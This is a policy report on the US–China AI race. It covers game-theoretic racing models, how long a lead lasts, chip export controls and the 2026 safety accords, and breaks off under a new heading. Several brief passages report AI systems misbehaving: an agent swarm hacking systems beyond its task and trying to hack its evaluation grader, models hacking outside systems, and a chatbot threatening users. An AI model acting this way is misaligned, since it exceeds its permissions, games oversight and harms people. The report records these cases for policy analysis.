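Game theorists call a situation with two stable outcomes like this a stag hunt, or a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligence presents a trust dilemma because the assumptions that make a race attractive also make it extremely dangerous. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be for a mutual pause to be stable. If neither side gains or loses by pausing, a 10% chance is enough when a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough when it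 is 99 times as bad. Leaders might not weigh the outcomes that way, though. One commenter points out that for an individual, superintelligence could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age.

Abraham and colleagues also study a longer contest, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and countries earn ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Suppose the shared cost is 20, so that accelerating alone is still tempting. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, restraint holds as long as careful development earns at least about 1.1 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it must earn at least 10 more. A government that profits from spreading AI and thinks AGI is far off, as Beijing seems to, has good reason to be careful, but less reason if it comes to expect AGI soon.

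Both models assume identical competitors, so neither directly describes a mixed race. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the United States may be more focused on frontier models and China on adoption, but leave this for later work. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds risks that accumulate over time and also finds that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

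### Why the rival's intention matters

The following example is invented for this report. A front-runner can deploy AGI now or wait. Deployment is safe with probability 0.9. Winning is worth 100, losing 0 and a catastrophe −1,000. Waiting is worth 60 if the rival also waits. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys.

Deploying yields 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −10. Waiting yields 60 if the rival waits and −100 if the rival deploys, which averages 60 − 160q, where q is the probability that the rival deploys. Deploying is therefore better only if q is above about 0.44. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.92.

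| Chance that the rival deploys | Catastrophe costs 1,000: deploy / wait | Catastrophe costs 10,000: deploy / wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 / 60 | −910 / 60 |
| 0.2 | −10 / 28 | −910 / −152 |
| 0.5 | −10 / −20 | −910 / −470 |
| 0.95 | −10 / −92 | −910 / −947 |
| 1 | −10 / −100 | −910 / −1,000 |

In the bottom row, deploying is better than waiting by 90 however bad a catastrophe would be, which is Tan's result. In every other row, a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting. A limited disaster that made governments take the danger more seriously could therefore slow a race between two countries if each were unsure whether the other would deploy, but not if each were certain that the other would.

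The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. The example assumes that a front-runner always wins if it deploys. If it won only half the time when both sides deployed, the threshold would be 0.61 instead of 0.44. If waiting were worth nothing even when the rival also waited, the threshold would fall to 0.1. A front-runner that can't see how it would use extra time may therefore rush because of a small chance that its rival will deploy.

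### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing is against a country's own interest. They start from the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to assume, and revise them in three steps. The table shows what one country gets in each situation. The numbers only rank the outcomes.

| Situation | As advocates of racing see it | Counting the dangers | Doubting the prize | Adding cooperation |
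|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Only this country races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a race between two countries because of the catastrophes it could cause. Part of the argument is that much safety research tests whether a model is dangerous, which is useful only if the developer can stop when it is, and a race makes stopping harder. Other precautions, such as laws against misuse or an agreement between the United States and China, depend on political work that doesn't get faster when AI development does. Not everyone accepts that faster development is more dangerous. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI could make relations between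 states more stable.

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. A country may need to be many steps ahead in capability to dominate others, and rivals can steal or copy the leader's models. AI that rapidly improved itself might produce such a lead, but it would also raise the chance that no human controlled the result. The third revision raises the value of mutual restraint, because countries that cooperate can share safety research, agree on tests, and check for and punish violations.

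Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy after the second revision. This is true only in a narrow sense, because a country then does equally well by racing or not if its rival holds back, and still does better by racing if its rival races. A country with any doubt that its rival will hold back would therefore race. The case against racing depends on the third revision, and the 5 in the last column is the payoff from cooperating. Two countries that are not racing but have no agreement would each get a payoff closer to 3.

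The assumption in the bottom row, that a country gets the worst outcome if it doesn't race while its rival does, matters most for a mixed race. Suppose Beijing instead expected to do tolerably well by applying AI that Americans had invented, and valued that outcome at 2. It would then prefer not to race even if the United States did, since racing too would get it only 1. The mixed race would be stable for as long as Beijing believed this.

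### How racing can make the rival race

American talk of global dominance could undermine that belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races may convince its rival that racing is the only protection against being dominated. The rival may also conclude, wrongly, that mutual restraint was never possible. In the invented example, Beijing first puts the chance of an American rush to deploy at 0.2. Washington then announces a crash programme, and Beijing raises its estimate to 0.6, above the threshold. American analysts see China speed up and raise their own estimate too, so each government now has good evidence of a race that neither wanted.

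*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and urges the United States not to provoke it. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, accepts that a country can easily win a race if no other country is competing, even if its racing draws others in. He asks what the winner would do next, with a lead of a year or two at most and rivals catching up.

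There is little direct evidence that American racing has changed Chinese policy. Transformer reports that when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan's opening line about a race for dominance made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is one remark about guardrails, not about a decision to pursue AGI. Some evidence also points the other way. In November 2024, the commission that advises Congress on China called for an AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project, and 16 months later China's new five-year plan still gave general AI only half a sentence. American racing does risk provoking China, but Beijing has so far been slow to react.

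### The case that the race is a fiction

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China is not racing to AGI. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers do not think AGI is imminent, and regard current AI methods as a promising step that probably won't be enough to reach it. It is unclear whether China's top leaders want AGI as Americans define it. The government had made no investment resembling a Manhattan Project, and was concentrating on using AI to move the economy away from low-cost exports.

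Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also think China is more interested in safety than Americans usually acknowledge. In February 2025, leading Chinese scientists and policy specialists, with government support, launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes and proposed international work on preventing serious risks. On this view, the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it. Amadori and colleagues quote a similar argument that "a race needs at least two competitors trying to win".

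China's plans and its limits on imported chips broadly support this case, since both point towards an applied programme. But the sources making the case overlap more than they seem to. Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite him for their view of China's aims. "Fiction" is also too strong now that the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have said they want AGI. It is fairer to say that American politicians describe a national race that Beijing has not entered.

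### What companies use the claim for

According to Transformer, technology companies have used the threat from China to argue against regulation since at least 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Meta later funded a group that ran advertisements telling Americans they were in an AI race with China. The group's chief executive said that a patchwork of state laws would help China surge ahead.

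OpenAI's comments on the White House's Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. In 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it says would let China gain superiority in AI. OpenAI may have used China to argue for its interests as early as 2017. The New Yorker reported that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that year that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

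The argument that the US must beat China appeals to politicians in both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a May 2025 Senate hearing where Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". It concludes that fear of falling behind has become a powerful argument against regulating AI.

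The claim could be true even if companies profit from it. Biden administration officials told reporters in private that keeping China from reaching AGI first mattered more than anything else, so many of them evidently believed it. Companies also don't always use the claim to argue for deregulation. Anthropic uses it to argue for stricter limits on selling chips to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Lawmakers still have reason to check the claim against evidence from China, because the companies that repeat it most have much to gain from it.

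### Hidden intentions

In the invented example, q is the chance that China deploys AGI before the front-runner has finished its precautions. It depends on both China's intentions and how capable Chinese developers are. A front-runner may reasonably hesitate to rely on what Beijing appears to want today, because a government can hide its aims or change them. But suppose an American developer thought there was an even chance that China was secretly racing, and a 40% chance that a racing China would deploy AGI before the precautions were finished. Then q would be 0.2, well below the threshold of 0.44. Even if the developer were certain that China was racing, q would be 0.4, still below the threshold. Uncertainty about China's intentions justifies haste only if China is also close enough to win, or if the precautions would take a very long time.

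Some signs that a country had decided to race would also be visible. Transformer notes that Beijing has made no concerted move to gather China's computing power in one place, which a serious state-led AGI project would need. Better training methods could make a project smaller and easier to hide. But governments have overestimated rivals' secret programmes before, so secrecy can cause false alarms as well as surprises.

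Tan considers what would happen if states could reliably inspect each other's progress. A leader that learned its rival could not deploy AGI for a long time could ignore it and deploy only when the expected benefits outweighed the risks. But near the end of the race, a laggard that learned its rival was about to succeed might deploy an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a promise to share the gains. Using the numbers from his model above, and assuming each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe, completely removing the incentive to rush would require giving the loser about 48% of the prize.

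### Preparation for a later sprint

An applied programme could also prepare a country well for a race. It pays for chips, trains engineers and collects data, which a government could later redirect towards AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves mention Chinese policies to give large and small firms more computing power and data. Another article for the Lowy Institute argues that if American laboratories reached superintelligence, Chinese ones would probably be well placed to follow closely. Unless the advantage was decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb.

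The possibility that China could follow closely whenever it chooses is a strong objection to treating a mixed race as permanent, but it gives the United States little reason to hurry. Arriving a few months earlier would not keep the United States ahead for long, and careless work would make the first system more dangerous. China's ability to catch up matters most after the first AGI, when Gwern's question about the winner's plans becomes urgent. Switching from applications to a sprint would also take time. Chips that serve customers are scattered across data centres rather than gathered in a training cluster, and a government that moved them would take them from businesses that had come to depend on them.

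### Rivals at home

The most serious problem with saying that only one side is racing is that several American companies are racing each other. Tan expects his result to hold for any number of competitors, and it may fit these companies better than it fits the two governments. If OpenAI is convinced that Google or Anthropic will deploy AGI anyway, the size of a possible catastrophe doesn't affect OpenAI's decision in his model, whatever China does.

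Having several rivals also makes the threshold easier to cross. In the invented example, a company should wait if it faces one rival with a 20% chance of deploying. If it faces three such rivals that decide independently, the chance that at least one deploys is about 49%, and the company should deploy.

Distrust of other companies' safety adds to the pressure. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". A developer that thinks its own AGI would be safer than a rival's has an extra reason to go first, and that reason gets stronger as the possible catastrophe gets worse. He cites Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman as leaders who have justified their work in roughly this way. If a front-runner in the example thinks its own system has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%, the threshold drops from 0.44 to 0.27. Several companies can believe this about each other at once, although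 they can't all be right.

American regulators could slow all these companies at once, but they could not slow Chinese ones. The downside of a common rule therefore depends on how close Chinese developers are and whether they are really racing, which is why the claim about China matters so much in the argument over regulation.

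## Whether a lead gives the front-runner time for safety

A developer well ahead of its nearest rival can finish later than it otherwise would and still be first. This is the best reason to think a mixed race is safer than a symmetric one, because a rival that concentrates on applications tends to fall further behind. In the race models, a long enough lead lets the front-runner take every precaution. But today's lead is only months long, and the front-runner may prefer to use that time for something other than safety.

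### From a safety margin to a slowdown

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in a 2024 essay, remembered mainly as a call to race, that a lead would give the United States time to work on safety. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and speed up progress so much that developers might face several new safety problems within a year. With a lead of a year or two, the United States could then give up part of it to concentrate on alignment, but with only a month or two it would have to continue regardless of what its researchers were finding. He therefore wanted a faster American programme and much tighter security at American laboratories, so that the country would still have its lead when those problems arose.

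Racing ahead and then using the lead for safety work gains less time than it seems to. Suppose the United States and China would both reach AGI in 2030 at their normal pace, and a crash programme would let the United States get there in 2028. If it uses the whole two-year lead for safety, it still finishes in 2030. The benefit is that it has those two years to study a nearly finished system instead of weaker ones. That may well be worth having, but it is worth much less if China responds with its own crash programme, or if the American government decides in 2028 not to wait.

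Dario Amodei later reached a similar idea. In January 2026 he wanted democracies to stay ahead of autocracies, partly by controlling chip exports to China, as Semafor reported. By September he thought this was no longer enough, and he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. They would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

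Two developments changed Amodei's mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up AI research across the industry since roughly the summer, and he feared that this research could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader evaluating them. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would probably still fall short of a catastrophe that kills 100 million people, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing as models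 improve.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
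2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products can look like a cartel.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

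The first step does not slow anyone down by itself, but promises to slow down are worth little unless outsiders can check them. The second deals with the race among American companies, which explains most of the haste described so far. Only the third applies to China. Since Amodei also believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the first two steps can slow democratic companies by no more than their lead, and any further delay depends on the Chinese government.

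### What the extra time would be for

Amodei says that proposals to pause AI made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying them to prevent such behaviour, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in relevant ways, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it to improve alignment. The public would also have longer to decide how it wants AI to be used.

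This is a better argument for slowing down now than for having slowed down earlier, and it fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's point that safety researchers need time with each generation of models. But it assumes that steady work will solve alignment. If progress depends on a new idea, researchers may spend a year documenting many failures without finding a remedy. That documentation would still have some value, because it can help persuade a company not to release a model.

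OpenAI's handling of GPT-4 is a partial precedent. The company finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, saying it had spent six months making it safer and better aligned. No competitor had a comparable model, so OpenAI could wait. By April 2025, when it had several close rivals, it was reportedly giving testers only days to evaluate new models. This change is roughly what one would expect if a lead allows a developer to be more careful.

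OpenAI's lead gave it time to test GPT-4, but during that time the company and its partner Microsoft also turned the lead into products. In November 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which used an older model and set off a commercial rush that later shortened testing across the industry. In February 2023, a month before GPT-4's official release, Microsoft put a version of the model into its Bing search engine, and the chatbot threatened some users.

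### Counting the months

Suppose an American developer finishes a system that its nearest Chinese competitor would need seven months to match on its own. Copying saves the competitor three months, so the American developer can hold its system back for four months of safety work before the competitor catches up. These figures are invented, and the table shows the results for other values.

| Situation | Lead without copying | Months the follower saves by copying | Months left for safety |
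|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Better security halves the copying | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| Chip controls delay the follower by two more months | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| The leader has overestimated its lead | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A spy steals the finished model | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| The nearest rival is another American company | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The published estimates of the American lead are based on models that Chinese companies have released, so they already reflect whatever those companies gained by copying. Subtracting the effect of copying from the measured lag of about half a year would count it twice. The measured lag is closer to the last column, before any allowance for error.

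Half a year is still well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. In the main example, the developer gets four months, a third of his lower figure. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time without sacrificing America's lead, but a leader that slows down keeps its lead only if the follower slows down too. Getting the time he wants would therefore require either China's agreement to slow down or a much longer lead than America has.

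A developer can also use up its four-month lead gradually. If it works at two-thirds of its usual speed for a year, it makes eight months' progress, and the follower catches up at the end of the year. This might be better than stopping completely, because researchers would have new models to study, but the total delay is the same. Either way, the lead gives the developer time for one careful launch and is gone before the next system, although every later generation also carries risk.

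Copying has two limits that make the leader's position somewhat better than this. First, copying can help a follower catch up with the leader but not overtake it, because by then there is nothing left to copy. A follower that depends on copying will slow down once it catches up, so a leader that waits a month too long may not fall far behind. Second, a follower can copy a model's answers only if it can use the model. A developer can prevent this for a while by keeping a finished system to itself during safety work, though it also gives up the sales.

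If AI keeps accelerating research, a month's lead will also represent more progress. When the leader works twice as fast as before, a four-month lead equals eight months of progress at the old rate. The leader might get more safety research done in that time, if AI could do some of the work reliably. By then, however, a stolen model would give the thief the leader's automated researchers. A theft would therefore do the most damage to the lead when it was most valuable, which is why Aschenbrenner emphasized security so heavily.

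### How followers catch up

The cheapest way for a follower to catch up is distillation. It sends the leader's model a huge number of questions and tasks, then trains its own model to imitate the answers. This saves the follower much of the work of working out what good answers look like. Records of a model reasoning through a hard problem or completing a long task are especially useful. The leader can close suspicious accounts and hide its model's reasoning, but it can't stop distillation entirely while it sells access to the public, because a customer who is copying the model asks much the same questions as one who is using it.

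The theft of a finished frontier model would end a lead in a day, because a trained model is a set of files and whoever obtains them has the whole model without paying to train it. Stealing methods or chip designs usually saves only part of the work. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking files about the company's AI chips and data-centre software while secretly working with Chinese firms. A theft of that kind could shorten a lead by weeks or months.

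Followers also learn from what leaders publish, and sometimes just from seeing that a leader has succeeded. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, without explaining its training method. Others could now see that the approach worked, so they knew which direction to search in. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way and performed about as well on many tests. DeepSeek published much of its method, so American companies could learn from it too.

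People who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge that companies rarely publish, such as which experiments failed. Yao Shunyu, for example, left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent in 2025. It is hard to stop knowledge from spreading this way without restricting where researchers may work. Job changes shorten American companies' leads over one another even more than their leads over foreign companies, because staff can change employers without changing countries.

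Secrecy slows most of this copying, but it conflicts with using the lead for safety, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's review showed. Embedded evaluators face the same problem every day, because the more they see, the more they could leak. Companies that stop publishing methods might also publish less safety research, since describing a technique for controlling a model often requires describing the model. A government that protects a lead too strictly could be unable to tell whether companies are using it for safety.

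### Whether export controls preserve the lead

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Developers need these chips to train large models, run the experiments that precede training, and serve customers, so a company without enough of them has to ration all three. If the controls work, they slow the follower without requiring the leader to go faster, which creates time that advocates of racing and advocates of care could both use. In his November essay, Amodei calls for the United States to seek coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line" on the controls.

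The most powerful Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy under licence in November 2026 was the H200, from the company's second tier, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, extending them to chips in data centres outside China. This closes an important gap, because Chinese companies can rent those chips to train models without owning or importing them.

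The best evidence that the controls are having an effect comes from the companies they target. Executives at Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu have blamed the controls for China's difficulty in catching up, and Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. The executives have an interest in getting the controls lifted, but their complaint is plausible. Their companies have also worked hard to get by with fewer chips.

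However, Chinese models are only about half a year behind after four years of controls, which suggests that the controls have not produced the one- or two-year lead that Aschenbrenner had in mind. The controls may still have helped, since the gap might have closed completely without them. Smuggling, rented hardware and the copying methods that need few chips partly explain why the gap is so small.

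Bessent reported a "paucity of orders" for the H200, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the export controls could hold for most of the period that matters, though he was defending his own government's policy. Shortages have given Chinese chipmakers guaranteed customers, and once their chips are good enough, Washington will have no further controls of this kind to apply.

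Controls can also reduce the front-runner's room for safety by making the follower more hostile. Under the race formula, a measure that lengthens the lead by a fifth but raises the follower's enmity by a third leaves the front-runner with about 10% less room for safety. Nobody has measured how much controls change either the lead or the enmity. Controls don't lengthen one American company's lead over another, because American companies can all buy the best chips. That lead is shorter, and it usually determines how long OpenAI or Google can delay a model.

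### Objections to spending the lead

The Trump administration's main objection to slowing American AI development is that it would help China. Bessent said in November that American laboratories needed to maintain their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A delay shorter than the lead would not put China first, but the size of the lead may also matter. If American defenders are safer with models six months ahead of the attackers' than with models two months ahead, every month of delay makes them less safe, even if nobody overtakes them. But defenders also need to be able to trust their own models, and the Hugging Face attack did not come from China.

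Some critics dispute the premise that a Chinese lead would be a disaster. Bauschard asked Amodei which capabilities a lead would be in and how long it would last. Those questions matter here because Amodei uses the danger of an authoritarian victory to limit how much he is willing to slow down. According to Semafor, his January essay named autocratic states' use of AI for repression as one danger. That danger is real, but a government can repress its own citizens with a model that is six months old. A lead prevents something only if the first to reach a given level gains lasting power over others, which is disputed. If that power would not last, democracies could risk slowing down by more than their lead.

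Others ask why companies should set the pace at all. Anthropic sells AI, and an industry-wide slowdown would give a company that was struggling against its competitors a chance to recover. Amodei's plan would limit the whole industry under some government control, and he writes that society must have a say, so he largely accepts that companies should not set the pace. The stronger evidence for this comes from OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, so the company had time to act on the warnings and did not use it.

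A related worry is that developers will use any lead to go faster. The front-runner's best model is also its best tool for building the next one, so a company that pauses loses progress on that next model as well as a few months of sales. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI introduced products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, and Altman said that it would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". According to Basu, it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Companies do sometimes hold back. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for failing alignment tests, but that delay lasted about a month. The record so far supports the view that a lead makes care possible, but gives much less reason to expect that a company will use most of its lead that way without an outside rule.

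The plan also needs China's agreement, and it is hard to see what China would gain from it. Amodei's third step would have China slow down while the United States kept its lead and its chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably see this as containment justified on safety grounds, and refuse even if he shared Amodei's fears about losing control of AI. Washington could offer something in return, such as access to the resulting technology or looser controls on chips for civilian use, but each concession would shorten the lead the controls are meant to protect. A deal is more likely if both governments come to believe that AI itself threatens them more than the other country does.

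### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump prefers for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control it recommends for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

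- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep the model from hacking into other systems
- a separate internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts

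The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. This covers part of Amodei's second step, but none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. The layers would still help anyone who later wanted to slow the industry, because a limit is easier to enforce in a company that already has auditors and a board committee with the right information.

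Trump described the accord, which no Chinese developer signed, as "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves. It creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino points out, although it says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

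### The hotline with China

A few days earlier, Trump and Xi Jinping had ended a summit in Washington with an agreement on AI. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. Wu found no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought the steps were important because working groups could keep problems from escalating.

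Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other quickly about a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the public documents do not explain who would staff the warning channel, which incidents count or what either government should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

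The hotline does not slow anybody down. It could help indirectly by giving the front-runner a reliable way to learn about accidents on the other side, so that it has less need to guess. The American agenda for the dialogue, as Bessent described it, also included checks on advanced systems before release, but China's public summary did not mention them. Trump was also inconsistent about how far he wanted to go. Before the summit, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. A week after the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

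Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that competition between the two countries would not affect this. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over chips and export controls remained.

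The timing slightly supports Amodei's third step. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China still came to an understanding on military AI, so controls do not rule out every kind of cooperation. But both sides would have to give up a great deal to slow down, whereas they give up little by keeping a human in charge of a major attack.

### The November principles and what is binding

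In November, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation. Three would make companies study and disclose dangers by requiring risk assessments, tests and audits, and evaluators who work inside the company. The other two would limit companies by keeping AI from taking over its own development entirely and by pacing progress across the whole frontier. Only limits of this kind would guarantee that companies used a lead for something other than speed. The limit on self-improvement would also apply to Anthropic, although having AI improve AI is central to its business plan. Amodei says the company has taken first steps towards following the principles voluntarily, and embedded evaluators have begun work there.

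| Measure | Legal force at the end of November 2026 | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Voluntary | None directly, but outsiders can check promises |
| White House accord | None | None |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Agreement between governments, with few public details | None |
| Understanding on humans in military decisions | Political commitment | None |
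| Amodei's five principles | Proposal | Would limit American developers |
| Chip export controls | American law | Slow Chinese developers |

Of these measures, only the export controls have the force of law, and they are designed to lengthen the American lead. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI. American policy therefore does more to create time than to ensure that companies use it for safety, and companies have strong commercial reasons to use it for something else.

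## Whether AI built for particular tasks is safer than AGI

One argument for preferring a mixed race to a symmetric one is that it contains fewer attempts at AGI. That is reassuring only if what the applied side builds instead is less dangerous than AGI. A chess program clearly is less dangerous, because it can only play chess. This is less obvious for software that runs a warehouse, writes to suppliers and uses the same kind of model as ChatGPT.

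### Three properties and four limits

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can take on, and intelligence is how well it does them. Many useful systems are high in only one or two of these. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is superhuman at a single game. A capable chatbot that only answers questions is general and intelligent but not autonomous.

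The combination matters because a system that lacks any one of the three properties is easier to contain. A system without autonomy needs permission to act, and a narrow system has few ways to cause harm. A system with all three could find a method its designers never considered and use it before anyone objected.

Aguirre proposes four kinds of limit:

- Developers would report the computing power they use to train and run large models.
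- Governments would cap that computing power, at first at 10²⁷ calculations in total behind any model's output and 10²⁰ calculations per second while it runs.
- Companies that build systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if nobody could prove negligence. A company could escape this rule by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable.
- Regulators would license models in tiers. The weakest would need only a notification, while the most capable would need numerical safety guarantees before development began.

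The first cap is about 50 times the computing power that went into GPT-4. Aguirre intends the caps to prevent superintelligence and concedes that they are probably too loose to prevent AGI. He relies on liability and licensing to prevent AGI, because they would give a company a financial reason to sell the passive version of a product when an autonomous one would also work. Most applied AI could continue much as before. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

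He admits two weaknesses. The first is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. In image recognition, the amount needed has fallen by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ calculations today would need about a hundredth as many in five years. The second, which matters more for an applied programme, is that trying hard to raise one of the three properties tends to raise the others.

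For example, a company that only wanted a more accurate assistant would also get a more capable agent. If a model gets each step of a task right 97% of the time, it will complete a 20-step task only about half the time, so somebody has to watch it. If it gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it has the same chance of completing a task of nearly 700 steps.

### Many services instead of one agent

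Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, questions whether anyone needs to put all three properties into one system. He expects AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a bounded task, such as translating a text, designing a part or developing new services. Together, the services could eventually do almost anything at a superhuman level, without any of them pursuing broad goals of its own. Agents would exist too, as products of these services. Drexler calls this model "comprehensive AI services", and in a 2018 talk at EA Global he said that "comprehensive" serves the same purpose as "general" in AGI.

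Drexler distinguishes a system's knowledge from its task. A translation service may need extensive knowledge of medicine, law and jokes, but its task is still to translate. If he is right, a model isn't dangerous merely because it is general.

Drexler's approach would not necessarily be slow. He argues that specialised tools could automate AI research and speed up progress without a self-improving agent, while people guided and monitored the work from outside. A country could therefore reach extremely powerful AI through what looked like an applied programme. Drexler also warns that these tools would bring "ample risks", because they could empower malicious people or help somebody build a dangerous general agent. His approach would give people more places to check what AI is doing, provided that they keep making the strategic decisions themselves. He expects competition to give them little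 reason to hand those decisions over.

### Why tools tend to become agents

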